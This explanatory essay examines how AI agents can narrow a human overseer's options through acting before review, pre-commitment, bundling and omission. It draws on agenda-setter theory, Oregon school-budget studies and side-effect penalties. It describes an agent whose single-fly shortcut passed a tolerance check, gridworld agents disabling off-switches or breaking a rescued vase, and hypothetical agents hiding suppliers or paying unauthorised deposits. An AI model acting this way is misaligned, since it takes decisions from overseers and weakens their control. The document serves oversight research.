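# How AI agents can narrow a human overseer's choices by acting before review

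## How people review the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools that change files, accounts or other systems. People who delegate work to agents usually keep the right to review it. They may approve individual steps, sign off on a plan or check the result, in each case to leave the decision with a person. The agent's earlier work can settle much of that decision before the review, because it affects which options are still open and which of those the reviewer knows about. Committees and legislatures have long had a similar problem with the people who draft their proposals.

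### Agents and delegated judgement

There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists some common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, applied a similar test when they recruited 17 software developers for interviews, and did not count tools that only complete lines of code as agents.

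The language model interprets the instructions, plans a series of steps and calls tools to carry them out. These tools might search the web, write to a database or make a payment. The firm that deploys the agent can set limits, for instance by withholding access to some systems or requiring a person's approval for some actions.

How much an agent does unsupervised is separate from what its tools let it do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that runs continuously in the background, unsupervised, with a calculator as its only tool. It has a lot of autonomy but can do very little. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can take one model with one set of tools and either require it to get approval before every step or let it run without approval.

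Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe giving an agent a goal as delegating discretion as well as action, since the agent decides what procedure to follow. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a software problem might have thousands of solutions and that agents switch between them, making an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later.

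### What an overseer can do

The overseer is the person entitled to approve, refuse, change or reverse what the agent does. The "reviewer" is the same person while they examine a particular request.

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act sets out the powers of people who oversee systems the Act classes as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide against using the system, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it. These powers concern the system's operation or the output it has already produced. The article does not give overseers a right to see the courses of action the system did not take.

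Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about an AI system, can see enough of what it is doing and have enough control over its permissions. A pause button, for example, doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. In the systems they observed, builders focused mostly on giving people ways to intervene, and much less on helping them understand the system or see what it was doing. They suggest this is partly because a confirmation prompt is often easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

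### Three points of review

People usually review an agent's work before each action, when it proposes a plan, or after it finishes. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, supports all three, and its documentation explains how each works.

In what Anthropic calls Manual mode, the agent stops and waits for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Refusing an action leaves things as they were, because it hasn't yet taken effect. But the user reviews only one action at a time, as part of an approach the agent has already chosen.

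The other weakness is the volume of actions to review. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If the research leader had to approve every item, delegating would save no time. Reviewing only overall patterns would still save time, but it is too coarse, because the harm from many small actions may become visible only afterwards. They propose that the person also set rules and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, and revise them after each inspection.

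Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They seem to treat permission prompts as routine. Most interactive sessions now start in auto mode, where a second model checks actions in the user's place and blocks some of them, including those that go beyond the request. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic advises against using auto mode to replace review of sensitive operations.

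Plan approval comes earlier in the work. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a proposal, but it normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can let the agent proceed under the classifier, let it proceed but check each edit, or send the plan back with instructions for changes. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. The reviewer still has many options at this stage, because the agent has done little and the plan describes the whole course of the work.

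Approving a plan is more useful if the agent then follows it. Several of the developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues assumed that it would, and took a good plan as evidence of good work, which spared them much of the effort of reading code. The researchers class this as a heuristic that favours efficiency over certainty. The assumption can fail because agents often revise their plans when they meet errors and obstacles. Even when an agent follows its plan, the reviewer learns about alternative approaches from the plan only if the agent included them.

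The third point of review is the finished work. In one Claude Code mode, the agent edits files in the user's working directory without asking, and the user examines the changes afterwards. The interviewed developers discussed inspection after the fact more than any other form of oversight, and they rarely watched an agent while it ran. Most of them gave their agents small tasks, which may explain why they saw little need to watch. Twelve of the 17 also worked at the researchers' company, so their habits may not carry over to longer tasks or less experienced users. One developer read and approved every line, while others relied on test results or skimmed.

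A reviewer who checks only an agent's result can miss a flaw in its method. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have computed averages for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used a single fly with a large amount of labelled data to stand in for all the others. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the final numbers fell within the permitted tolerance and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's procedure.

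Reviewing an agent's procedure takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents, which left an auditor 7,230 words to read. If the audit finds an error, someone has to redo or undo work the agents have already done.

Firms can combine the three. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, and advises companies to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

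### Refusing and choosing

What the overseer can achieve at any of these points depends on the menu and the fallback. The *menu* is the courses of action that the overseer can still choose and knows about at the moment of review. A supplier whose offer has expired is not on the menu, and neither is a supplier nobody has mentioned. The *fallback* is what happens if the overseer refuses the proposal. Political scientists call it the reversion point or the status quo. When an agent asks to run one command, the fallback is that the command does not run, but when it presents finished work, the fallback may be that the work stays in place until somebody removes it.

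Long before language models existed, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described how automation can narrow a person's choices. Their ten-level scale is summarised in Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. Over the next three levels, it offers a complete set of alternatives, then a few, then a single suggestion. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the sixth, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and at higher levels it acts first and informs the person afterwards. The person can therefore still approve or veto an action after the computer has narrowed the alternatives to one.

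Shneiderman objects that the scale has only one dimension and argues that designers should aim for both high automation and high human control. On that view, an agent could do all the research on five suppliers unaided and still present all five to the person who decides.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between refusing and choosing with an agent that has to write a report on the economic effects of generative AI. In one design, the agent consults the user and may ask what the report most needs to do. In a more autonomous design, it picks a format itself, a casual document in bullet points, and asks only for confirmation. The agent offers other formats only if the user rejects this one.

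Let *v(x)* be the value of option *x* to the overseer, *p* the proposal and *f* the fallback. A reviewer who can only accept or refuse gets at best the larger of *v(p)* and *v(f)*, while one who can choose from the whole menu gets the largest *v(x)* on it. Since the menu includes both *p* and *f*, the second value is never smaller than the first and can be much larger. A reviewer who sends a plan back with comments is somewhere in between, because they can ask for any change they think of but not for an alternative nobody has told them about.

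The comparison assumes that reviewers judge options correctly and that looking at them takes no time or effort. When comparing options takes time, a busy person may be better off with one decent proposal than a long list. Feng and colleagues therefore think the more autonomous design is ideal for tasks with many low-stakes decisions, though they worry that inattentive users will approve things they did not mean to.

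An agent can reduce a reviewer's options, or worsen the outcome if the reviewer refuses, in four ways. *Acting before review* means making a change first, so that the reviewer must accept it or do the work of reversing it. *Pre-commitment* means taking a step before review, such as making a promise to a supplier, that makes it harder to change course later. *Bundling* combines separable decisions into one request, which the reviewer must approve or refuse as a whole. *Omission* leaves a feasible alternative out of what the reviewer sees.

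An agent can make any of these moves without intending to limit anyone's choice, and the effect on the overseer is the same whether the cause is a shortcut, a default setting or a deliberate plan. The economic theory of delegation usually assumes that the agent has interests of its own, but Baum and colleagues assume only that an AI agent may have dispositions that diverge from what the person wanted. Ordinary product design can also be enough to narrow the overseer's choices. Anthropic states that Claude Code's auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, and an agent that does not ask has to settle the open points itself.

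### Replacing a booking system

Suppose a firm asks an AI agent to propose a replacement for its booking system. One manager, the overseer, will decide. The firm has five options, and the table gives the value of each to the overseer, accounting for cost, quality and risk. The figures are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter. If the overseer rejects the agent's proposal, the firm keeps its current system, which is the fallback.

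The agent's score depends on how quickly it gets a new system in place, not on the values in the table. Supplier C gives it the highest score, followed by supplier A. When every option is available, the overseer picks the trial.

| Option | Value to the overseer | Standing on the agent's speed score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current system (fallback) | 50 | No replacement |
| Quick move to supplier C | 30 | First |
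| Move to supplier A | 60 | Second |
| Move to supplier B | 80 | Behind A |
| Trial of supplier B alongside the old system | 85 | Behind A |

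## When an option counts as removed

In the booking example, the manager would choose the trial of supplier B if all five options were open. To tell whether the agent took that choice away, we compare the menu at the review with the menu the manager would have had if the agent had behaved differently. That alternative behaviour is the *baseline*. The agent has *removed* an option if the manager could have chosen it under the baseline but can no longer choose it on the same terms.

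### Four forms of removal

The simplest way to remove an option is to make it impossible. If the agent turns down supplier B, and B gives its last installation slot to another customer, the overseer can no longer choose the move to B or the trial.

The agent can also leave an option open but make it worth much less to the manager. Suppose it pays supplier A a deposit that the firm forfeits if it goes elsewhere, and the manager counts that loss as 30 points. The trial then falls from 85 to 55 and the move to B from 80 to 50, while supplier A stays at 60. Approving A is now the manager's best choice, although the trial is still available.

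Almost any act makes some option slightly harder to take, so this form needs a threshold. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats agents' actions as insurable risks, offers a possible model. Under its definition, an action has side effects if it changes certain outside things, such as ledgers, legal commitments or messages to third parties, and the agent cannot freely reverse the change by itself within time and cost limits set by contract. A firm could set similar limits for its overseers, such as an hour of staff time.

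An agent ties an option to something else when the overseer can no longer have one without the other. For example, it might negotiate a package in which supplier B's trial comes with a three-year support contract that the firm doesn't need. If the contract is worth −40, the package is worth 45, which is less than keeping the old system. But if the agent only describes the trial and the contract in one request, and the manager can approve the trial without the contract, the trial alone is still an option.

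Finally, an option can be available but unseen. If the agent's report covers only suppliers A and C, the manager will pick A at 60, even though B would sell them a trial. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls this "agenda control". He considers it the subtlest of three ways AI could erode human agency, because people would not know about the options it excluded. It is also the easiest form of removal to reverse, if somebody mentions the missing option in time.

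These forms describe what happens to the option, and they don't correspond one to one with what the agent does (acting before review, pre-commitment, bundling or omission). An agent that acts before review might destroy an option or only make it harder to choose, and a signed contract can destroy one option while making another harder to choose.

### Persuasion, lies, threats and overstepping

An agent that argues well for supplier A may change the manager's mind about which option is best. The manager still knows about the trial and can have it at the same price, so the agent has not removed an option. A false claim that supplier B's software crashes every week is dishonest, but it also changes only the manager's opinion of an option that remains open. A false claim that B has withdrawn its offer does remove an option, because the manager no longer knows that B is available.

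Someone who threatens to penalize an overseer's choice must still decide, once the overseer has chosen, whether to carry out the threat. If an agent instead arranges for the penalty to follow automatically, as with the forfeited deposit, it has already made the option worse for the overseer.

Exceeding authorization is different from removing options. An agent that reads a salary file it was told to leave alone has acted outside its authorization, but every booking system is still available. An agent can also remove options with full permission, for instance when the manager tells it to cancel the old system. The number of permission violations is therefore a poor measure of how far an agent has narrowed the manager's choices.

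Any of these can do more harm than removing a minor option. The distinction matters mostly because the remedies differ. For example, a second opinion may protect the manager against a persuasive agent, but it won't recover a deposit.

### Choosing a baseline

Every act rules something out, if only because it takes time. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of going hiking, which means you can't reach the airport as quickly. Whether an agent has removed an option therefore depends on the baseline. The table applies three baselines to the booking example.

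| What the agent does | Had it never acted | Had it waited at this step | Had it done only what was authorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the old system without permission | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Cancels the old system on the manager's instruction | Removed | Removed | Not removed |
| Schedules a deletion of the old system's data without permission, then lets it run two days later | Removed | Not removed by the second step | Removed |
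| Ignores an instruction to ask supplier B for more time, so B's offer lapses | Not removed | Not removed | Removed |

Most of the theory on baselines comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Researchers wanted to discourage side effects without listing every possible one, so they subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested several baselines for this penalty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They used gridworlds, which are small simulated maps where an agent moves one square at a time.

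Using the state of the world when the agent started as the baseline holds the agent responsible for changes it did not cause. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so with this baseline, agents with either of the two main penalties learned to take it off the belt. An office agent with the same baseline might try to stop colleagues from making their own decisions.

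Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline solves this problem, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too, but it creates another. In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call *offsetting*.

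The stepwise baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the current step, given everything it had already done. Using this baseline removed the incentive to offset in the vase test. However, it can miss delayed effects, like the scheduled deletion in the table, because the schedule is already part of the baseline by the time the data disappears. The usual fix is to simulate what follows if the agent does nothing after each step, so that the deletion counts on the day the agent schedules it.

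In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that offsetting is sometimes desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it so that the wind does not knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for opening the door and gives no credit for closing it. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that allows this kind of offsetting but not the kind that undoes the task.

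Doing nothing is not always safe either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Spilling coffee makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for it.

Comparing the agent with one that did only what was authorized avoids some of these problems. Such a driver would follow the road, and such a research assistant would request quotes but not pay deposits. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy to measure an agent against one that always delegates to the human. But instructions are often vague about what is authorized. If the manager says only "sort out the booking system", two people could reasonably disagree about whether that covers a deposit.

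The authorized baseline is the best guide to whether an agent made a decision that the overseer had reserved for themselves. But it can obscure how far the overseer's options have narrowed, because an authorized cancellation removes an option just as completely as an unauthorized one. An overseer who gave permission without realising what it would rule out also needs the comparison with inaction.

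### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* measures how many possible futures an agent has closed off. Let *R(s; x)* be how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*. It equals 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there, and a discount can make it smaller the longer the journey takes. If *s* is the current state, *s′* the baseline state and *n* the number of possible states, the measure is:

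d(s; s′) = (1/n) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The measure is the average loss of reachability across all states. Suppose there are five states, all with reachability 1 under the baseline. If the agent's action puts two of them out of reach and halves the reachability of a third, the measure is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.5. States that become easier to reach do not offset the loss.

A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one. In a gridworld where the agent had to push a box out of its way, this measure did not stop it from pushing the box permanently into a corner. Relative reachability did stop it, because a box in a corner rules out many more states than a box that can still move.

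Turner and colleagues generalised the idea as *attainable utility preservation*. Instead of counting states, they ask how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals. For each goal *i*, *Qᵢ(s, a)* is the reward the agent could expect in the long run if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

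The designer then scales this sum, multiplies it by a chosen weight, and subtracts the result from the agent's reward for its task. The other goals need not include the designer's actual goal. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects, since wrecking a room interferes with most things anyone might want to do there.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses, which matters when an agent can disable its off-switch. Doing so makes the agent better able to pursue nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In a comparison across five gridworlds, attainable utility preservation passed every test. Relative reachability, with the design choices Turner and colleagues gave it, failed two: it disabled the off-switch and put the rescued vase back on the belt. They expected it to pass both tests if it used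 their baseline and penalised gains, so the result is mostly evidence for those two choices. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also stop an agent from making changes that people want.

The penalty can also understate delayed effects. In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent disables the off switch shortly before a shutdown. Comparing that act with a single step of inaction gives a penalty of 1, while comparing it with the shutdown itself would give 250 at the discount rate they used. The version of their agent that had no model for simulating later steps failed the off-switch test for this reason.

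Both measures have other known weaknesses. Krakovna and colleagues say that exact relative reachability is not practical beyond gridworlds, because it compares every pair of states and needs a simulator to compute the baseline. Lindner and colleagues add that a measure of impact cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones unless somebody specifies what is valuable. In their example, a chemical plant penalized for the mass of its waste would release a little poison rather than a lot of oxygen. The penalty's weight is also hard to set, because the agent does nothing if the weight is too high and causes damage if it is too low, and the range in between may be very narrow. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this problem by adjusting the weight while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

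The main limitation of both measures for human review is that they track what the *agent* can still achieve. If an agent changes the password to the booking system and keeps the new one, it loses no options, but the manager is locked out. The measures would also miss most omissions. If the agent leaves supplier B out of its report, buying from B is as reachable as before, but the manager doesn't know about it. A measure of the overseer's options would have to model what the overseer can do and what they know, which is much harder than simulating a grid.

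### What a lost option is worth

If the manager knows the value of every option, the loss from a removal is the value of the best option on the baseline menu minus the value of the best one left. Removing the trial loses 5 points, because the manager's best remaining option is supplier B, worth 80, instead of the trial, worth 85. Removing both B and the trial loses 25 points, while removing the quick move to C loses none.

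People rarely know exactly what they will need later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus from which a person will later pick one item. Some people consider a menu at least as good as any smaller menu drawn from it, and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. A person certain of their preferences would have no reason to strictly prefer the combined menu, since it would be worth only as much as its best item, which is already on one of the two menus. Kreps proved that such choices can be explained by treating the person as uncertain about their future tastes.

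Suppose the firm is equally likely to have one branch or two next year. One booking system is worth 70 with one branch and 40 with two, and another is worth 40 with one branch and 70 with two. Each system has an expected value of 55. A manager who can wait and then choose will get 70 either way, so keeping both options open is worth 15 more than settling on one now.

Environmental economists developed a related idea about irreversible decisions. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by Claude Henry in the same year showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues preservation when development is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restated the argument using a tract of land that an owner can preserve or develop in each of two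 periods. An owner who preserves the land in the first period can learn more about the benefits before choosing again in the second, whereas developing it in the first period settles both.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that finds an old archive while tidying a firm's files. Deleting the archive saves 10. If the firm keeps the archive, it may later want to restore the records. Restoring them has a 0.2 probability of being worth +100, perhaps because they settle a dispute with a client, and a 0.8 probability of being worth −20, because the work would be wasted. Keeping the archive without restoring it is worth 0.

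The firm can keep the archive, find out whether there is a dispute, and restore the records only if they are useful. Keeping the archive is then worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20, which is twice the 10 that deletion saves. An agent that assumes the firm must decide today whether to restore the records instead calculates 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 20 = 4, and favors deletion because 4 is less than 10.

The difference between 20 and 4 is the *quasi-option value*, 16. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of learning, given that the option has been preserved. It cannot be negative, since a person can ignore what they learn. Another common measure subtracts the value of the best decision available without learning, which is deletion at 10, from the 20 for keeping the archive, for a net gain of 10. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses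 the same name for this second kind of difference. Either way, the firm should keep the archive.

This result depends on the firm being able to learn whether the records are useful before it decides. If it could never find out, keeping them would be worth 4 and the agent would be right to delete them. Deletion would also be right if the chance of a valuable restoration were below 10%. In real decisions, the value of waiting can be modest. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which this value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

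Human review is one way a firm learns. The manager may know about the client dispute when the agent does not, and if the agent deletes the archive before asking, that knowledge can no longer affect the decision.

### Hard cases

An option still counts as removed even if the manager would never choose it. Supplier C, at 30, is one example. Removing it does no measurable harm as long as that valuation holds, but the agent may be wrong about what the manager wants, and some people also value having a choice for its own sake. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* separates this intrinsic preference from the wish to stay flexible. The current booking system is a more important example. The manager would not choose it while better options are open, but it is the fallback, and if the agent cancels it, refusing a bad proposal becomes much harder.

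**Acts reversible only with some loss.** Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an agent's action exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the person responsible must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. When exact restoration is impossible, they distinguish actions whose remaining effects are limited and acceptable to the person responsible from ones that are harder to repair. A sent email fails the third condition even if the agent can delete its own copy.

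Their experiments also show that undoing a change can itself cause damage. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original text and erased the colleague's work. Merging the versions worked if the two had changed separate paragraphs, but not if their edits overlapped. A change can therefore become harder to undo without losing work while it waits for review, and an option that was open on Monday may count as removed by Friday. Judging how hard a change is to undo is also difficult. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft ratings of software tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI, only 75 of the new ratings matched the old ones, and 67 were more cautious.

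A manager can lose options because an agent waits for approval. Suppose supplier B's offer expires on Friday and the manager is away until Monday. If the agent waits, the manager loses both the move to B and the trial, and the best remaining option is worth 60 instead of 85. Under either inaction baseline, the agent has removed nothing, yet the manager is 25 points worse off. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that delay can gradually reduce the benefits of an action or miss a window of opportunity. Delay is worthwhile only if people expect to be better informed later or expect the action itself to become more beneficial.

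Whether the agent removed an option depends largely on what it told the manager. If it gave clear notice of the deadline before the manager left, the manager could have decided early or authorized the agent to accept, and chose not to. If the agent knew about the deadline and didn't mention it, the manager didn't know to decide before Friday, so the agent removed that option by omission.

An agent that finds 200 suppliers should not make the manager read about all of them. If the manager set a budget, the agent is authorized to leave out the 150 suppliers that exceed it. If the agent chooses the shortlist itself, the other suppliers can still count as available as long as the manager knows they exist, knows why they were left out and can easily look them up. An agent that ranks suppliers by speed of installation without saying so could leave out a better supplier without the manager ever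 knowing.

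## The power of whoever writes the proposal

When a manager can only accept or refuse a proposal, whoever writes it has a good deal of power over the result. Political scientists call this person or body the *agenda setter*, because it decides which proposals reach the people who vote or approve. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much a setter can gain from one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and researchers later tested their answer on school budgets in Oregon.

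### One offer, take it or leave it

In the model, a public body, such as a school board, asks local voters to approve its budget. The board wants the largest budget it can get, perhaps because its superintendent sincerely believes that the schools deserve the money. If the voters refuse, spending goes to a fallback that the law sets in advance, such as last year's budget or zero. There is only one vote, the board knows what the voters want, and nobody else can put a budget on the ballot.

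If two candidates competed for office by promising budgets, both would move towards the amount that the voter in the middle likes best. A setter with a monopoly faces no such pressure, because no rival will make the voters a better offer if they reject the setter's.

The arithmetic is simple for a single reviewer. Let *m* be the amount the reviewer likes best, and suppose they like other amounts less the further they are from *m*, equally in both directions. Let *q* be the fallback amount, somewhere below *m*. The reviewer accepts a proposal *p* if it is no further from *m* than the fallback is:

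|p − m| ≤ m − q

Every amount from *q* to 2*m* − *q* passes this test, so a setter who wants more proposes 2*m* − *q*. The reviewer is then indifferent between accepting and refusing, and is assumed to accept.

If the reviewer's ideal budget is 100, the setter can get 110 when the fallback is 90 and 200 when the fallback is 0. In both cases the reviewer ends up no better off than if they had refused, although 100 was feasible. Each dollar taken off the fallback adds a dollar to the largest budget the reviewer will approve. When the fallback is at or above the reviewer's ideal, the setter cannot get any increase.

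A setter with more modest aims proposes no more than its own ideal. If that ideal is 120, it proposes 110 when the fallback is 90 and 120 when the fallback is 0.

Romer and Rosenthal proved, without assuming symmetry, that a worse fallback never reduces what the setter can get. They assumed only that each voter has one favourite amount and likes other amounts less as they move away from it in either direction. Suppose a voter prefers a budget of 110 to a fallback of 90. Their favourite must be above 90, so they prefer 90 to 80, and therefore also 110 to 80. The setter therefore never loses a vote for a larger budget when the fallback is lowered.

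One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Building the new bridge means destroying the old one, and voters pay for it through a special tax. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for the new one. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, if a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. But if the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win a majority for a budget so large that every voter would prefer a smaller one.

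The model also implies that tighter control can backfire. Voters may be better off if the setter can levy some tax without asking them, because rejecting its proposal then hurts them less. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted that zero-base budgeting, a reform then before Congress, would restrain government agencies. It would have required agencies to justify their programmes from scratch every few years. If Congress was too busy to examine the proposals closely, an agency could make it choose between a generous budget and no programme. A firm takes a similar risk if it lets its booking contract lapse each year so that somebody has to justify renewing it.

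In the booking example, the agent prefers supplier C, the quickest option, but the manager would refuse it because C is worth 30 and the old system is worth 50. The agent therefore proposes supplier A, worth 60, and the manager accepts. If the old system were worth only 10, the agent would propose C, and the manager would approve it because it would still be better than the old system, even though the suppliers are the same.

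| Value of the fallback | Replacements the manager would accept | What the agent proposes | Value to the manager | Loss compared with choosing freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | B, trial of B | B or the trial | 80 or 85 | 5 or 0 |
| 50 | A, B, trial of B | A | 60 | 25 |
| 10 | A, B, C, trial of B | C | 30 | 55 |

The reviewer in the budget example did no better by accepting than by refusing. The manager does a little better because the agent has only four replacements to choose from, so it cannot adjust its offer until the manager is indifferent between accepting and refusing.

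### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon let each school district raise a certain amount of money every year without a vote. If the school board wanted more, it had to ask the voters. Romer and Rosenthal give a simplified version of the formula for the amount that needed no vote, where *t* is the current year:

q = base × 1.06^(t − 1916)

The base came from the district's spending in 1916. It varied widely, and in many districts it was so low that the fallback was effectively zero. Education Week (1989) reported that 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no permanent tax base and had to ask voters for money every year. In several cases the voters had refused and schools had shut.

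This made Oregon a good place to test the model, because a school board in 1971 could not change what its district had spent in 1916. If voters' wishes alone determined budgets, two districts with similar families and taxes should have proposed similar budgets, even if their fallbacks differed.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated how proposed spending per student varied with family income, the cost to local taxpayers, the number of students per family and the fallback. They also estimated that a fallback below $211 per student was too low to keep schools open. The average first proposal was $957 per student. Boards with fallbacks just below the $211 threshold proposed 14.3% more than those just above it, with a standard error of about five percentage points.

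The simple model did less well above the threshold, where proposals rose with the fallback instead of falling. Romer and Rosenthal's later version, in which the setter does not know who will turn out to vote, does not predict whether proposals will rise or fall with the fallback. The Oregon figures are therefore good evidence that a disastrous fallback helps the setter, but weaker evidence that every small change in the fallback matters.

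Voters' beliefs about the fallback also mattered. State aid averaged $229 per student, and districts would have received it even if the local budget failed. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters behaved almost as if this aid did not exist. Had they known about it, nearly all of them would have thought their district could keep its schools open if voters rejected the budget. A manager who wrongly thinks the old booking system is about to fail is in the same position. Even if the system is worth 50, the agent can get supplier C approved if the manager thinks the system is worth 10.

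In 1987 Oregon's voters approved a "safety net" that let a school district keep levying the previous year's tax rate if voters rejected its budget. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987) reported that 19 districts used it after a run of failed votes in August, and another 18 after votes in mid-September.

Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, used the reform to test the model again. Before 1987 the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending, without adjustment for inflation. Corcoran and colleagues found that this safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by using the fallback as a threat. Other things may have changed in Oregon at the same time, but the reform is a useful addition to the 1971 comparison because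 it changed the fallback within the same districts while the boards still wrote the proposals.

### Withholding proposals and ordering votes

A setter can also keep a matter off the agenda, which political scientists call *gatekeeping*. Suppose the reviewer's ideal is 100, the fallback is 130 and the setter wants as much as possible. The reviewer would reject anything above 130 and the setter does not want anything below it, so the setter sends no proposal and 130 stands.

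Gatekeeping is most useful to a setter who already likes the fallback. Suppose a different agent monitors the firm's software contracts and is scored on uninterrupted service. It learns that supplier B would offer a trial, worth 85 points to the manager compared with 50 for the old system, but never tells the manager. The manager loses 35 points without approving or refusing anything, and the records contain no request to show that a decision was missed.

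This works only while nobody else raises the matter. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987) traces the power of committees in the US Congress to the rules on who proposes, amends and vetoes, and in what order. The House of Representatives has explicit procedures to weaken its committees' gatekeeping monopoly. A manager can ask whether there is a better booking system, but has to think to ask.

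When a group decides by majority vote, the order of the votes can matter as much as the proposals. Suppose three directors are choosing a site for an office. The first ranks the sites north, south, east. The second ranks them south, east, north. The third ranks them east, north, south. Two of the three prefer north to south, two prefer south to east, and two prefer east to north. If the chair puts north against south first, north wins and then loses to east. If the chair starts with south against east, south wins and then loses to north. As long as the directors vote for whichever site they prefer in each round, the chair can get any of the three sites by choosing the order.

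McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that such cycles are normal when majorities vote on questions with several dimensions, such as how much to spend on both schools and roads. A chain of majority votes can lead from almost any outcome to almost any other, so someone who controls the agenda can reach almost any outcome, even one that every voter likes less than some alternative.

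In practice the chair's power may be smaller. Feld, Grofman and Miller found significant limits on it, because it is much easier to move a series of votes towards the centre of the voters' preferences than away from it. They expect plausible agendas to end up near the centre.

McKelvey's theorem is about groups, so it applies to an agent that reports to a board but not to one that reports to a single manager with consistent preferences. In the booking example, the trial wins every comparison, whatever the order. If the manager approves each change in a series only when it improves on the last, the manager's position can only get better. The order can still matter if a lone reviewer gets tired and stops before the best option comes up, or if the reviewer's fallback gets worse between requests.

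### Why an overseer might accept a narrower choice

Giving one party control of the agenda has advantages. Romer and Rosenthal point out that a single setter always produces a decision, where majorities might otherwise keep switching between options, and that having one setter keeps the effort of deciding low. Economists and political scientists have also found reasons to give a better-informed proposer some power.

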